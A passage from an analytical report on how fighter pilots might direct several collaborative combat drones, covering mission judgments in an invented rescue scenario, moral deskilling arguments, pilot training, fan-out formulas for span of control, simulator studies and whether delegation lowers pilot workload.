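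An air force could also cancel the benefit of a good design by giving each pilot more drones. The delegation view holds only if "design" includes the size of the team and the pilot's training as well as the screen.

Researchers would have to measure attention and command in the same experiment to find out whether a design avoids the trade-off. Fighter pilots could fly the same simulated missions with three kinds of drones: some that propose everything and wait for approval, some that need detailed orders, and some that accept plays with gaps. The researchers would record how well the pilots flew their own jet and how long they looked at the drone display. They would also give the pilots information the software didn't have, such as a radio call about a damaged friendly aircraft returning without a working IFF, and check whether that information changed what the drones did.

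The plays would pass the test if, in the busiest minutes of the mission, they took about as little attention as the approvals and let pilots act on their extra information about as often as the detailed orders did. Those minutes have to be measured separately because an average over two hours could hide a few disastrous ones. The design would fail if pilots stopped using the extra choices in those minutes and the drones attacked the damaged aircraft, even if the plays worked well on a quiet patrol.

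## What a mission manager has to judge

Whether a pilot commands drones or only watches them depends partly on what is left to decide once software does the flying. Officials tend to describe this in general terms. In Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who works on the Air Force's plans for autonomous aircraft, says machines should take over procedural tasks so that people can concentrate on judgment in the "gray space" of warfare. That space contains at least seven kinds of judgment:

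- setting the aim and its limits: what the drones are there to achieve, and what they must not do even if it would help
- dividing tasks among machines: which drone does what, given its position, fuel, sensors and weapons
- choosing how much to delegate: how much of the method to leave to the software for each task
- deciding which aircraft to risk, and for what: which one goes where an enemy may shoot it down, and whether the likely gain is worth it
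- weighing a doubtful identification: how likely it is that a contact is hostile, and how bad each possible mistake would be
- noticing that the plan no longer fits: seeing that the orders have become wrong, even though the drones are carrying them out correctly
- recalling or abandoning a machine: when to bring a drone home, and when to give it up because saving it would endanger something more important

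### Ninety seconds over the sea

Suppose an enemy has shot down a jet, and a helicopter with a crew of four is lifting the jet's two airmen out of the sea. An F-22 pilot and four CCAs are protecting the helicopter. Before takeoff, the pilot gave the drones three limits: ask before firing, stay out of a neutral country's airspace, and fly home after a minute without a datalink. Drones One and Two are patrolling to the northeast, Three is near the F-22, and Four is alone to the northwest.

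Two unidentified aircraft appear, and neither answers an IFF query. One is approaching from the northeast at about 600 miles per hour and will be close enough to fire at the helicopter in ninety seconds. The drones' software rates it 80 percent likely to be hostile. The other is thirty miles from the helicopter, coming from the northwest at 240 miles per hour. It could be an enemy drone or a civilian propeller plane. At the same moment, Four's link cuts out.

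The pilot first decides that the aim is to get the helicopter away safely. Shooting down an intruder is useful only if it helps with that. The pilot assigns One and Two to the fast aircraft because it will arrive first, and sends Three to look at the slow one. One and Two may choose their own routes as long as they stay between the fast aircraft and the helicopter. Three gets stricter orders to keep its radar off, use its camera and stay five miles away, because an armed jet flying straight at a civilian plane could cause an accident.

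Thirty seconds have passed. Some aircraft has to get close enough to identify the fast one, and that aircraft will be the first within range of any missiles. The pilot sends One, which has the least fuel, and keeps Two and the F-22 back.

Then the pilot remembers from the morning's briefing that the airmen in the water had been flying with a second jet, which left to refuel and should be back by now. It was supposed to return from the south, but its crew might have taken the shortest route to their friends. Nobody entered any of this into the software, which based its 80 percent estimate on speed, direction and the missing IFF reply. Over the radio, the pilot tells the aircraft northeast of the helicopter to turn hard right.

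At fifty-five seconds, Four's link comes back just long enough for one order. Four's preset route home passes close to the slow aircraft, and if the link fails again, the pilot won't be able to warn Four of a collision. The pilot orders Four home by a southern route instead. This gives up the nearest view of the slow aircraft, and Three will take a few minutes to reach it.

At seventy seconds, the fast aircraft turns right. An enemy might have turned because it detected One, so the turn doesn't prove much, but the pilot holds fire. A few seconds later, One's camera shows that the aircraft is an American jet. When the ninety seconds are up, nobody has fired, Four is on its way home, and the slow aircraft is still unidentified and six minutes from the helicopter.

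If the fast aircraft had been an enemy, the delay might have killed all six people. In the table, a decision is tactical if it was about what would work, and moral if it was about whose lives to put at risk and on what evidence.

| Decision | Kind | Could people have settled it in the software beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the helicopter's safety ahead of shooting down an intruder | Both | Yes, by ranking the aims |
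| Match drones to the two aircraft | Tactical | Yes, from distance, speed, fuel and weapons |
| Give a loose order for the fast aircraft and a tight one for the slow one | Both | Partly, with a rule about keeping clear of slow unidentified aircraft |
| Expose One first | Tactical between drones, moral between a drone and a person | Yes, by ranking the aircraft |
| Suspect that the second jet has changed its route | Tactical | Only if somebody had entered the jet and thought of the possibility |
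| Hold fire on the fast aircraft | Moral | No, except by forbidding the shot altogether |
| Recall Four by a different route | Both | Mostly, if the rule for lost links took account of newly detected aircraft |

Software could therefore have handled much of this. Matching drones to contacts is probably the easiest part to automate, since CCAs have already flown in formation and carried out long-range tactics together, as Stassis reported. The decision to hold fire was the hardest to settle in advance because it depended on a fact nobody had thought to enter. But an invented story can't show how often that happens, and a pilot on routine patrols might go months without facing such a decision.

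### Flight leads and mission command

Most of these judgments would be familiar to a flight lead, who also assigns targets, decides who attacks first and calls off attacks without steering anyone else's aircraft. Penney (2022), in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, expects pilots to manage CCAs much as they would lead a crewed formation, with the drones subordinate to them as wingmen are.

The job also resembles mission command, the military doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them choose how. Armies adopted it because the person on the spot often sees more than the commander and because communications fail. Both reasons apply to a drone like Four. U.S. Air Force slides from 2026 use similar language, describing CCAs as "battle managed" rather than flown, and directed by "intent-based commands".

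But human subordinates also understand things that nobody tells them. Ray O'Mara, a former F-15 pilot who wrote his doctorate on AI and autonomy, gives an example in the Mitchell Institute podcast *CCA and Pilots*. A pilot told to join the others at a certain point understands that this includes starting the engine, taxiing and taking off without crashing. He says that adaptability "has to be built in" to a machine. A human wingman in Four's position would probably have kept clear of the slow aircraft without an order. One in Two's position, having sat through the same briefing, might have thought of the missing jet before the lead did.

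"Intent" therefore means less on the Air Force's slides than in mission command. A CCA receives a goal, but it has the reason for the goal only if somebody has put that reason into a form the software can use. Better software will probably infer more of what the pilot leaves unstated. Pilots may not want too much of this, because the inferences will sometimes be wrong and the drone will be harder to predict.

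The difference is greatest when a subordinate departs from the plan. O'Mara explains that after a flight, pilots look for where events diverged from the plan and ask whether each divergence was appropriate, because sometimes it was. Wingmen in modern fighters fly tens of miles from their lead and are free to interpret the battle for themselves, according to Air University's *Modernizing 5th Gen Fighter Pilot Training*. The lead can reasonably assume that a wingman who leaves the plan has seen a reason to, but a drone that does so may have found a better move or malfunctioned, and the pilot can't easily tell which from the maneuver.

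A machine also can't object on grounds of conscience. Engineers can program it to block certain actions, but it won't question an order within those limits. If the F-22 pilot had forgotten the briefing and ordered a shot at the fast aircraft, a human wingman with doubts might have said "wait", but none of the four drones would have. Replacing wingmen with drones therefore removes people who might catch the lead's mistakes.

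A commander can also sacrifice a drone without grief. Penney suggests using CCAs as "missile sinks", which draw enemy missiles away from crewed aircraft. She notes that a replacement drone is exactly as competent as the one it replaces, whereas an air force that loses an experienced pilot also loses the experience. No decent flight lead could treat a wingman this way, so the comparison fails here, and the difference makes the pilot's job easier. Sending One ahead was a much easier decision than sending a person would have been.

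At up to about $30 million each, the four drones could still be worth $120 million, and a drone lost in the first minute isn't available in the tenth. Having no crew aboard the drones can also encourage recklessness toward other people. A pilot who would never send a wingman straight at an unidentified aircraft, which may have a crew, might readily send a drone.

Finally, flight leads brief their own wingmen, but a mission manager may take over a drone in mid-flight. At the Air & Space Forces Association panel *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Matthew Jensen of the Air Force's CCA tactics unit said that "potentially dozens of different people" might interact with one drone in a day. A pilot could therefore inherit a rule for what the drone does when it loses its link, chosen by someone else for a different mission.

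### Practice in judgment, or the loss of it

Supporters of CCAs expect the role to improve pilots' judgment. Jim Sears, a retired general and former deputy head of the Air Force's training command, argues in IDGA's *How CCA Will Transform Military Flight Training* that autonomy shifts the pilot's job toward planning, leadership and tactical decisions. IDGA runs defense conferences, and Sears chairs one of them. O'Mara similarly argues that if a pilot can manage fifteen tasks and a sixteenth would ruin all of them, handing five to a machine lets the pilot take on up to twenty in total.

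The extra tasks could be good practice. Pilots who repeatedly assess doubtful tracks, choose which aircraft to put at risk and decide when a plan has failed might well get better at all three, especially if other pilots criticize their decisions afterwards.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor also emphasizes practice, but is much more worried. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) follows Aristotle in treating virtues such as courage and compassion as habits acquired by repeated action. They depend on practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. Soldiers who no longer decide when and how to use force will get less practice at deciding well, and Vallor calls the result "moral deskilling". Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, likewise warns that autonomous weapons will encourage slackness and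 erode military ethics.

Vallor doesn't think human supervision solves the problem. Approving or vetoing a machine's decision takes a much narrower set of skills than making the decision. The supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to decide and dozens of machines to watch. A good supervisor also needs to have made similar decisions many times and learned from the mistakes, which becomes difficult if machines make those decisions. After F-16 and F-15 pilots each directed two drones in a training event, the Air Force Research Laboratory said that such aircraft let operators keep "strategic and ethical oversight". Vallor's argument casts doubt on that reassurance, because operators who only oversee decisions get less practice in making them.

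The argument is strong against passive monitoring but weaker against the pilot in the story, who approved or vetoed very little. That pilot set the aim, gave each drone a job, chose which one to expose and worked out why the software might be wrong. Vallor allows for cases like this and treats whether a technology deskills people as an empirical question about each use. Computers, for example, moved many office workers from filing and copying to more demanding work.

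However, the role could easily shrink. On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, said that operators already face an overwhelming cognitive load. Trevithick reports that he wants fighting alongside CCAs to require only "a relatively simple set of decisions" that are largely intuitive. If software achieves this by making the hard decisions before they reach the pilot, pilots will get no practice making them.

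Cropsey could reply that experts also decide intuitively. Vallor agrees, and describes virtue as partly the ability to see the right course quickly, without laborious calculation. But people develop this intuition through years of difficult cases. A display that makes a doubtful track look clear might let a novice decide as fast as an expert without having the expert's judgment.

The Air Force has a little evidence from its simulators. Colonel Timothy Helfrich told the AFA panel that pilots at first wanted all the information available and control over everything the drones did. After seeing the software perform hundreds of times, they asked for less information and began giving orders more like sports plays. They may have learned what mattered, or they may have stopped looking. Helfrich didn't say how often they noticed a drone doing something wrong, which would help show which explanation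 is right.

Pilots also need to find out after a mission whether they delegated well. Jensen said that software engineers had been searching through code to explain what the drones did, which won't work in an ordinary debriefing. His unit has been working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory on a better method. The laboratory's *Human-AI Mission Debrief Enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a tool that lets pilots query flight data and assess how a mission went. Jensen would eventually like to ask a language model why a drone acted as it did. That could help a good deal, provided the answer gives the real cause rather than just a plausible story.

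*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, takes the moral question seriously but criticizes the term "deskilling" and the usual picture of autonomous weapons behind it. Vallor's defense of moral skill is weak where it holds that losing the skill would be bad even if machines made better decisions, much as it would be sad if people could no longer make beautiful things by hand. This would probably not persuade civilians whose lives the better decisions saved, and Vallor accepts that lower casualties must count. It is harder to dismiss Vallor's more practical argument that somebody has to be good enough at these decisions to recognize when the machine has made a bad one.

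### Judgments made before takeoff

A skeptic might say that this debate focuses on the wrong people, because whoever programmed the limits had already made the real judgments. The table gives this objection some support, since people could have settled most of the seven decisions at least partly in advance. Rebera and Wood (2025) discuss a related view, that as technology removes risk from one side, the ethics of war should rely less on soldiers' virtues and more on rules.

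Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, place much of the responsibility even earlier, with the commanders who assess a CCA's data. They want commanders to rate this data on seven criteria, including security and trustworthiness, before sending the aircraft out. Their example is an electronic warfare drone, which an enemy could mislead with false signals. A commander who accepts poor data for such a drone takes a serious risk well before any pilot sees a track.

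Still, the mission manager makes some of the early judgments. The F-22 pilot chose all three limits before takeoff, with more time to think than the fight would allow. Jensen regards mission planning and debriefing as just as critical as the flight, and says planners must give the drones requirements and constraints. A pilot who helps with this is doing part of the mission manager's job before the flight.

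A pilot who has never seen the limits is in a much weaker position. Hayhurst and colleagues say that meaningful control requires the operator to understand how the targeting system works, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinize the machine's targeting decisions. Someone who doesn't know that a drone will fly home after a minute without contact would struggle to meet the first condition, at least for that drone's movements.

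Somebody also has to notice when a limit gives a bad result. Flying home after a minute was a sensible rule, but it would have taken Four close to a plane that might have had civilians on board. Vallor makes the same point about rules of engagement, which can't prevent disaster if nobody is skilled at applying them. Vallor doubts that the software's programmers could get that skill from ethics textbooks or simulators, since neither offers real moral practice.

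The skeptic is right that the balance will probably keep shifting, as each exercise reveals cases like Four's route home and engineers write rules for them. Pilots will then have fewer decisions, but those left will be stranger and harder, which is roughly what Bainbridge predicted for operators of automated plants.

### Choosing and training the managers

Air forces are only beginning to work out who should do this job. In 2022, General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said of the professional development of future CCA operators, "I'm gonna tell you, I don't know," according to TWZ's *New Details On The Secretive Air Force Plan For Teaming Fighter Pilots*. He expected young captains to figure out how to use the aircraft by flying with them.

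By February 2026, the Air Force had named the new units "autonomous fighter squadrons", but Jensen said it was still deciding what kinds of people to put in them. It might use people from existing specialties or train them for a new one. Jensen, who flew the Reaper, set up the tactics unit with an F-35 pilot. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to direct CCAs from the air, so for now the Air Force is choosing its airborne managers by the aircraft they fly.

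None of the officers on the AFA panel said how many years a mission manager should have served. Sears comes closest, saying that the necessary skills develop over time and become more important as pilots train to be flight leads and then mission commanders, who direct larger groups of aircraft. A related piece from IQPC, IDGA's parent company, adds to this progression the Air Force Weapons School, where experienced aviators take the most advanced tactical course. If these accounts are right, managing several drones is not a job for a new pilot.

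Jensen seems to hope that pilots will need little training to use the tablet's controls. When asked whether it needed a guidebook and a training syllabus, his unit replied that nobody has a manual for their smartphone. A pilot might learn how to send a drone on patrol in a few minutes, but still need years to learn to judge when it should come back.

The U.S. Air Force slides list "stovepiped training systems" and "restrictive guidance" among the cultural obstacles to using CCAs on a large scale. Some of the training system is already changing. In May 2026, the Air Force announced that the units that teach pilots to fly the F-35, F-16 and MQ-9 would move to Air Combat Command, so that students encounter operational tactics earlier. Pilots will also learn from exercises such as Emerald Flag, which CCAs were to join alongside crewed aircraft, as Trevithick (2026) reported in September in *USAF's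 Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*.

But experienced pilots are scarce. Mitchell Institute's *Want Combat Airpower* (2025) reports that the US Air Force has been short of about 2,000 pilots for more than twenty years, and that over half of the missing pilots are fighter pilots. It adds that experienced pilots take years to produce and are crucial to developing new ones. RAND, a research organization, has modeled how quickly squadrons can develop pilots, using the time a pilot takes to become a flight lead as one of its two main measures.

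Drones could make that problem worse. Today's flight leads learned the job as wingmen, by watching a lead make decisions and hearing other pilots criticize those decisions afterwards. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, told the AFA panel that people first imagined CCAs in a normal fighter formation, with one crewed aircraft and three drones. He advised against copying old formations, for tactical reasons. That formation would also leave no places for human wingmen. An air force short of pilots might find it attractive anyway, but if it used the formation, it would later have to choose mission managers from people who had never flown as wingmen.

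## How many aircraft one person can manage

The formation Brigadier General Epperson described, with one crewed aircraft and three drones, requires a pilot to manage three drones at once, which none of the F-22 flights tested. Robotics researchers have a standard way of estimating how many robots one person can manage, which they call "fan-out".

The estimate depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person takes, on average, to check on a machine and get it working properly again. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give the basic formula, which the computer scientists Olsen and Wood proposed in 2003:

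fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can patrol for 60 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the pilot takes 15 seconds to give one. The pilot can instruct four other drones during those 60 seconds, and so can manage five in total.

This assumes that drones ask for help one at a time, that the pilot is never idle while a drone needs something, and that the pilot always turns to the right drone. Mary Cummings, Paul Mitchell and others at MIT therefore added waiting to the formula. Nehme and Cummings describe three ways in which a drone can lose time:

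- in interaction, as when a drone circles while the pilot works out a new route for it
- in a queue, when a second drone needs a route and the pilot is still busy with the first
- through lost awareness, when a drone needs help and the pilot hasn't noticed

Interaction time already includes the first of these, so the corrected formula adds only the other two:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue waits + lost-awareness waits) + 1

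With invented numbers, the correction makes a large difference:

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot only manages drones, and no drone ever waits | 60 s | 15 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Drones sometimes wait | 60 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| The pilot also flies a jet, which doubles interaction time | 60 s | 30 s | 15 s | 2.3 |

The last row probably overstates how many drones one pilot can manage. If the pilot spends twice as long on each drone, the others will also wait longer for their turn. Doubling that wait to 30 seconds as well lowers the number to exactly two.

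### Requests that arrive together

An average can hide a long wait. If five requests get an immediate answer and a sixth waits 90 seconds, the average is also 15 seconds. The long wait may not matter if the sixth drone only needs permission to return for fuel, but the formula gives it the same weight if the drone has found an aircraft approaching a rescue helicopter.

A NASA model of air taxis, small passenger aircraft that a remote pilot would supervise from the ground, shows more clearly how quickly waits grow. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) modeled only one of the pilot's tasks, making radio calls to air traffic controllers. They took the lengths of 1,075 exchanges from an earlier simulator experiment with twelve pilots, then ran 1,000 simulated half-hours for each fleet size from four to twelve aircraft.

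With four aircraft, a call waited about 6 seconds on average, and the pilot was busy 28 percent of the time. With twelve, the average wait was 56 seconds, almost ten times as long, and the pilot was busy 80 percent of the time. In one of the twelve-aircraft runs, the pilot made calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break. These figures are optimistic because the model allowed no time for the pilot to switch attention between aircraft.

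Saephan and Sadler also cite earlier research in which operators did worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The basic fan-out formula doesn't account for this limit. If each drone needs 15 seconds of the pilot's time in every 75, five drones would keep the pilot busy all the time, four would take up 80 percent of it, and three would take up 60 percent. A pilot who has to stay below 70 percent can therefore manage only three, even if no drone ever has to wait.

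The air taxis reached their radio checkpoints at different times, but their calls sometimes came in clusters. As a result, for a given number of air taxis, some of the longest queues occurred in the runs where the pilot had the most free time overall. Drones in combat are more likely to need help at the same time, because a single event can disrupt all their plans. If an enemy radar comes on in their patrol area, four drones may need new routes within seconds.

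Neglect time also changes during a flight. A drone might need nothing for ten minutes on the way to its patrol area, then need an instruction every twenty seconds once missiles are in the air. The same pilot could manage eight drones on the way out and fewer than two in the fight. A single figure for span of control applies to only one of these situations, and the number of drones a pilot takes should be based on how many the pilot can manage in the fight.

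A mixed team complicates the estimate further. The formula assumes identical machines, but a pilot might have one drone that carries missiles and another that jams radars. Nehme and Cummings note that switching between different kinds of vehicle takes extra time, because the operator has to recall how each one works. In their simulation, though, some mixed teams improved performance, provided that the mix left the operator less busy.

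### Experiments on operator capacity

Most of the experiments behind the usual figures date from the 2000s. Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to simulated robots in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that adding robots helped up to about eight, after which the benefit diminished. Olsen and Wood thought the limit depended heavily on the task.

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed simulator experiments and recorded the largest number of aircraft or missiles that operators controlled effectively in each. Software handled basic flight control in every experiment.

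| What the operator supervised | What else the software did | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | Nothing | 1 |
| The same drones, with some help | Followed routes, or sounded alerts | 2 |
| A group of drones | Proposed actions and waited for consent | 4 |
| Combat drones | Proposed targets and routes and waited for consent | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defenses | Helped with routes and recommended what to do | 5 |
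| Munitions that search for targets | Navigated and divided the work among themselves | 8 |
| Aircraft under an air traffic controller | Resolved navigation problems unless the controller objected | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Navigated alone, and asked before changing a mission | 12 |

Operators managed up to four or five vehicles with some help in navigation and management by consent, in which software acts only after the operator approves. They managed eight or more only where software could navigate or act without waiting for approval.

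The experiments differ too much for an air force to use the table to look up how many aircraft one of its own operators could manage. Cummings and colleagues had to estimate the level of automation afterwards, from studies designed for other purposes. In most of the studies, experts judged by observation whether the operators were doing well enough. A Tomahawk flies fast and doesn't come back, so an operator has little time to do anything with it except change its target. The eight search munitions depended on abilities that no real munition had yet. None of these operators was also flying a fighter. The review mentions a demonstration by the British company QinetiQ in which someone in a fast jet controlled several drones, but gives no figure for it.

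In an experiment by Heath Ruff and colleagues, operators with up to four drones performed better and had better situation awareness under management by consent, where the automation waits for approval before acting, than under management by exception, where it acts unless the operator objects. This is a reason not to reach eight aircraft per person simply by removing the approvals.

The other, by Robert Dunlap, tested four, six and eight combat drones and settled on a limit of four. Operators had grown used to accepting the software's "usually correct proposals", and at higher levels of automation they destroyed more things that weren't targets. Those operators might have looked very capable if judged only by how many drones they kept flying.

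Cummings and colleagues also describe a better way to set the limit, which is to find the number of drones that gives the best mission results. They combined an experiment on attacking air defenses with a model that added up the costs of fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. Using too few drones led to missed targets, and using too many left drones waiting. The best number was between two and four, and performance became much worse beyond about five. This range is probably the most relevant of the older figures to CCAs, because it comes from a combat task and is based on results. But it applies to an operator who isn't also flying an aircraft, and to software that is now almost twenty years old.

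A more recent experiment had a higher limit on an easier task. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a headset that displayed a three-dimensional model of a building site, with small copies of the drones moving around it. The pilots supervised simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones. They could take manual control of one drone while the others continued on their own.

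With five to ten drones, the pilots kept track of the situation. With more than ten, they mostly waited for alerts and reacted to them. This resembles the shift from managing to monitoring, and it happened even though the pilots were experienced and the interface was designed to prevent it. Six pilots are too few to show exactly where the change begins, and because the task involved a building, the results may not apply to targets that move or shoot back.

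### Seventy-six delivery drones

Civil operators already watch far larger fleets. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) studied six pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Each pilot supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas for an hour with about 30 drones in the air and another hour with an average of about 76. In both hours, crewed aircraft came close to the delivery area and the weather turned bad. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their workload from body sensors, and asked them what was going on.

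The larger fleet made almost no difference. The pilots' estimated workload never reached the level the researchers defined as overload. They answered 96 percent of the questions correctly with the larger fleet and 93 percent with the smaller one. They also clicked and checked things about 22 percent less often with the larger fleet, although every pilot managed it second and was familiar with the task by then.

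The results from Adams and colleagues show that an additional drone doesn't necessarily add work. But they go too far in writing that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse, because the job they studied barely grows with the fleet. Wing's software assigns the orders, flies the deliveries and deals with most problems. The pilot has essentially two options: pausing operations so that no more drones take off, or telling drones to land at once. The study left out the landing command, so pilots could only pause operations, and one pause works as well for 76 drones as for 30.

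The pilots hardly needed to look at individual drones. With the larger fleet, more than half of their glances went to a display of crewed aircraft, and only about a fifth to Wing's own display. They were watching the airspace for anything that might require a pause, and the airspace was the same size with either fleet.

A CCA pilot has to tell drones apart, give them different tasks and decide which one to risk. The pilot may also have to act within seconds, against an enemy who is trying to deceive the drones. Stopping everything is a safe response to most problems in package delivery, where it usually just makes a package late, but a drone that stops helping in combat may leave someone else exposed.

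A low workload didn't guarantee that pilots would notice a change. In the hour with the smaller fleet, the researchers changed the weather report to one that called for a pause. When a question about it came up about two minutes later, four of the six pilots hadn't noticed and paused, although they had plenty of spare capacity.

The figure for a harder civil task is closer to those from the military experiments. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports a study in which pilots each successfully supervised four aircraft "even in complex situations". Researchers at the same university found that one person could manage 76 aircraft in another job. The fan-out formula would predict this difference if each of the four aircraft needs much more of the pilot's attention.

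### Three to eight per fighter

Past proposals called for three to eight CCAs per fighter, but Trevithick reported on December 2, 2026, that the number the Air Force now expects one person to manage is "not entirely clear".

The corrected formula shows roughly how long each proposal would require drones to operate unattended. In the worked example, the pilot who also flies a jet spends 30 seconds interacting with each drone, and each drone waits 15 seconds for attention. To manage three drones, that pilot must be able to leave each one alone for 90 seconds. Managing eight would raise this to five and a quarter minutes, assuming the wait stays at 15 seconds despite the longer queue. Current software might well manage five minutes on a quiet patrol. In a fight like the rescue over the sea, where an unidentified jet was ninety seconds from firing range, almost everything important would happen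 while the pilot was attending to other drones.

A pilot can save time by giving one order to several drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that when every robot needs its own command, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. If one 15-second order serves three drones, each takes only 5 seconds of the pilot's time. With 60 seconds of neglect time and no waiting, the basic formula gives thirteen drones instead of five. Group orders also help explain how one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots in a set of exercises described in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*.

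In a doctoral thesis, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found that group orders were necessary for directing large teams but made it harder to observe and direct individual machines. That may be acceptable for three drones patrolling the same stretch of coast, but it would be a problem if the pilot needed to send the drone with the least fuel to look at a doubtful contact and keep the other two back.

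By December 2026 the Air Force had decided which collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) to buy first and which fighters' pilots would direct them, but it had not announced how many each pilot would direct. That number would be hard to set sensibly before the Air Force chooses its main software supplier, because the software will largely determine neglect time, which is how long an aircraft can operate without the pilot's attention. Software that requires help twice as often could cut the number of aircraft a pilot can manage by almost half.

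Frank Kendall's planning figure of two CCAs per fighter is for deciding how many jets to buy, so it doesn't show how many one pilot can manage either. If four fighters fly with eight CCAs, each pilot could direct two, or one pilot could direct all eight while the other three pilots fight. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another, according to Trevithick. A suddenly overloaded pilot could then hand two drones to someone less busy. This might be more useful than a fixed ratio, as long as the recipient isn't in the same fight and equally busy.

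Lieutenant General Cropsey's warning that pilots "risk drowning" in data suggests that the Air Force doesn't yet consider the higher ratios of drones to pilots safe. He wants the Air Force to make its mistakes in simulators before it puts pilots at risk. A simulator is also the cheapest place to add drones one by one until a pilot's performance falls.

### Better software and unexamined drones

The obvious way to reach eight is to build drones that need less help. When a drone can plan its own route around a new radar, the pilot no longer has to do it, and the formula correctly counts this as longer neglect time. The pilot can spend that time on another drone without losing anything.

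But neglect time depends on what counts as working acceptably. Engineers might find that a drone keeps to its area and avoids collisions for twenty minutes without help, and still not know how long it can go without mistaking an airliner for a bomber. If they put the twenty minutes into the formula, the result will be a large number of drones, but it won't account for the mistake that matters most.

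The number of aircraft a pilot can manage also depends on how accurately the pilot estimates how long each one can work alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that splits neglect time into how long a robot can work alone and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the team falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In their experiment, the two most common older models predicted that people could manage more robots than they did. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed in a different test that the new model was more accurate.

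If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds but a nervous pilot checks it every 30, the basic formula gives three drones instead of five. Better software won't help that pilot until the pilot trusts it. A pilot who thinks the same drone can manage two minutes appears to have time for nine, but each drone will perform badly for about half of the time it is left alone. Perkins concludes that team size depends on how well the person's attention matches the machines' abilities, not on autonomy alone.

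Better software doesn't give the pilot more time. Suppose a pilot can spare 20 seconds of every minute for cross-checks, and each check takes 5 seconds. The pilot can then make four checks a minute, which is enough to check each of two drones every 30 seconds, or each of eight drones every two minutes.

This is harmless if the drones alert their operator when they need help. Software can often do that for problems it can detect, such as low fuel, a blocked route or a failing sensor. But it can't flag a mistake it doesn't detect. In the rescue over the sea, the software had no way to detect that it lacked a fact from the morning's briefing. Better autonomy therefore raises the span of control for detectable problems, but for mistakes the software misses, it may only increase the number of drones that nobody is examining.

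Human commanders don't personally check most of what their soldiers do either, but a general has officers and sergeants at every level who do, and who can recognize mistakes the soldiers themselves have missed. A pilot managing eight drones may have nobody in between to check the drones' work.

The software could become so reliable that checking hardly matters, but how reliable it would have to be depends on how many drones the pilot is watching. Suppose each of four drones makes one mistake in ten hours that it can't detect itself, and the pilot catches half of them. Two mistakes get through. Suppose the air force then buys software that makes half as many mistakes and doubles the team to eight drones. The team still makes four mistakes in ten hours, but the pilot looks at each drone half as often. If the pilot now catches only a quarter of the mistakes, three get through. To bring the total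 back to two, each drone would have to make a third as many mistakes as it did originally, rather than half.

Eight drones do more work than four, so even three mistakes would be a lower rate per drone flight hour. An air force might reasonably accept three mistakes if they were missed radar sites, but if they were shots at friendly aircraft, it would have good reason to keep the team at four drones and use the better software to reduce the number of mistakes.

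## Whether delegation lowers workload

The commander view assumes that delegating work to drones frees some of a pilot's attention, and manufacturers make a similar claim. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2026) published Lockheed Martin's short summary of a live flight in which a person aboard a crewed aircraft used a tablet to direct two stand-ins for CCAs. Lockheed wrote that autonomy can "cut pilot workload" but gave no figure and didn't say what workload it was comparing against.

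The comparison matters a great deal. Three drones that fly themselves are far less work than three drones that a pilot has to steer, but they are more work than no drones at all. Delegation could turn out in three ways:

- lower load: software takes over a task, and the pilot has attention to spare
- the same load with more output: the pilot stays just as busy, but the team achieves more
- overload with default acceptance: the pilot has too much to do and lets the machines' proposals through

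Experiments and models best support the conclusion that delegation leaves workload the same and increases output. Workload does fall when software takes over a task someone was doing by hand and nobody adds new work. The evidence on overload is mixed, mostly because researchers have rarely overloaded their participants.

### How researchers measure workload

The standard tool for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. People rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, how well they did, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt. Researchers often just average the six ratings. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 percent of the papers at CHI 2024, a leading conference on how people use computers, used the questionnaire.

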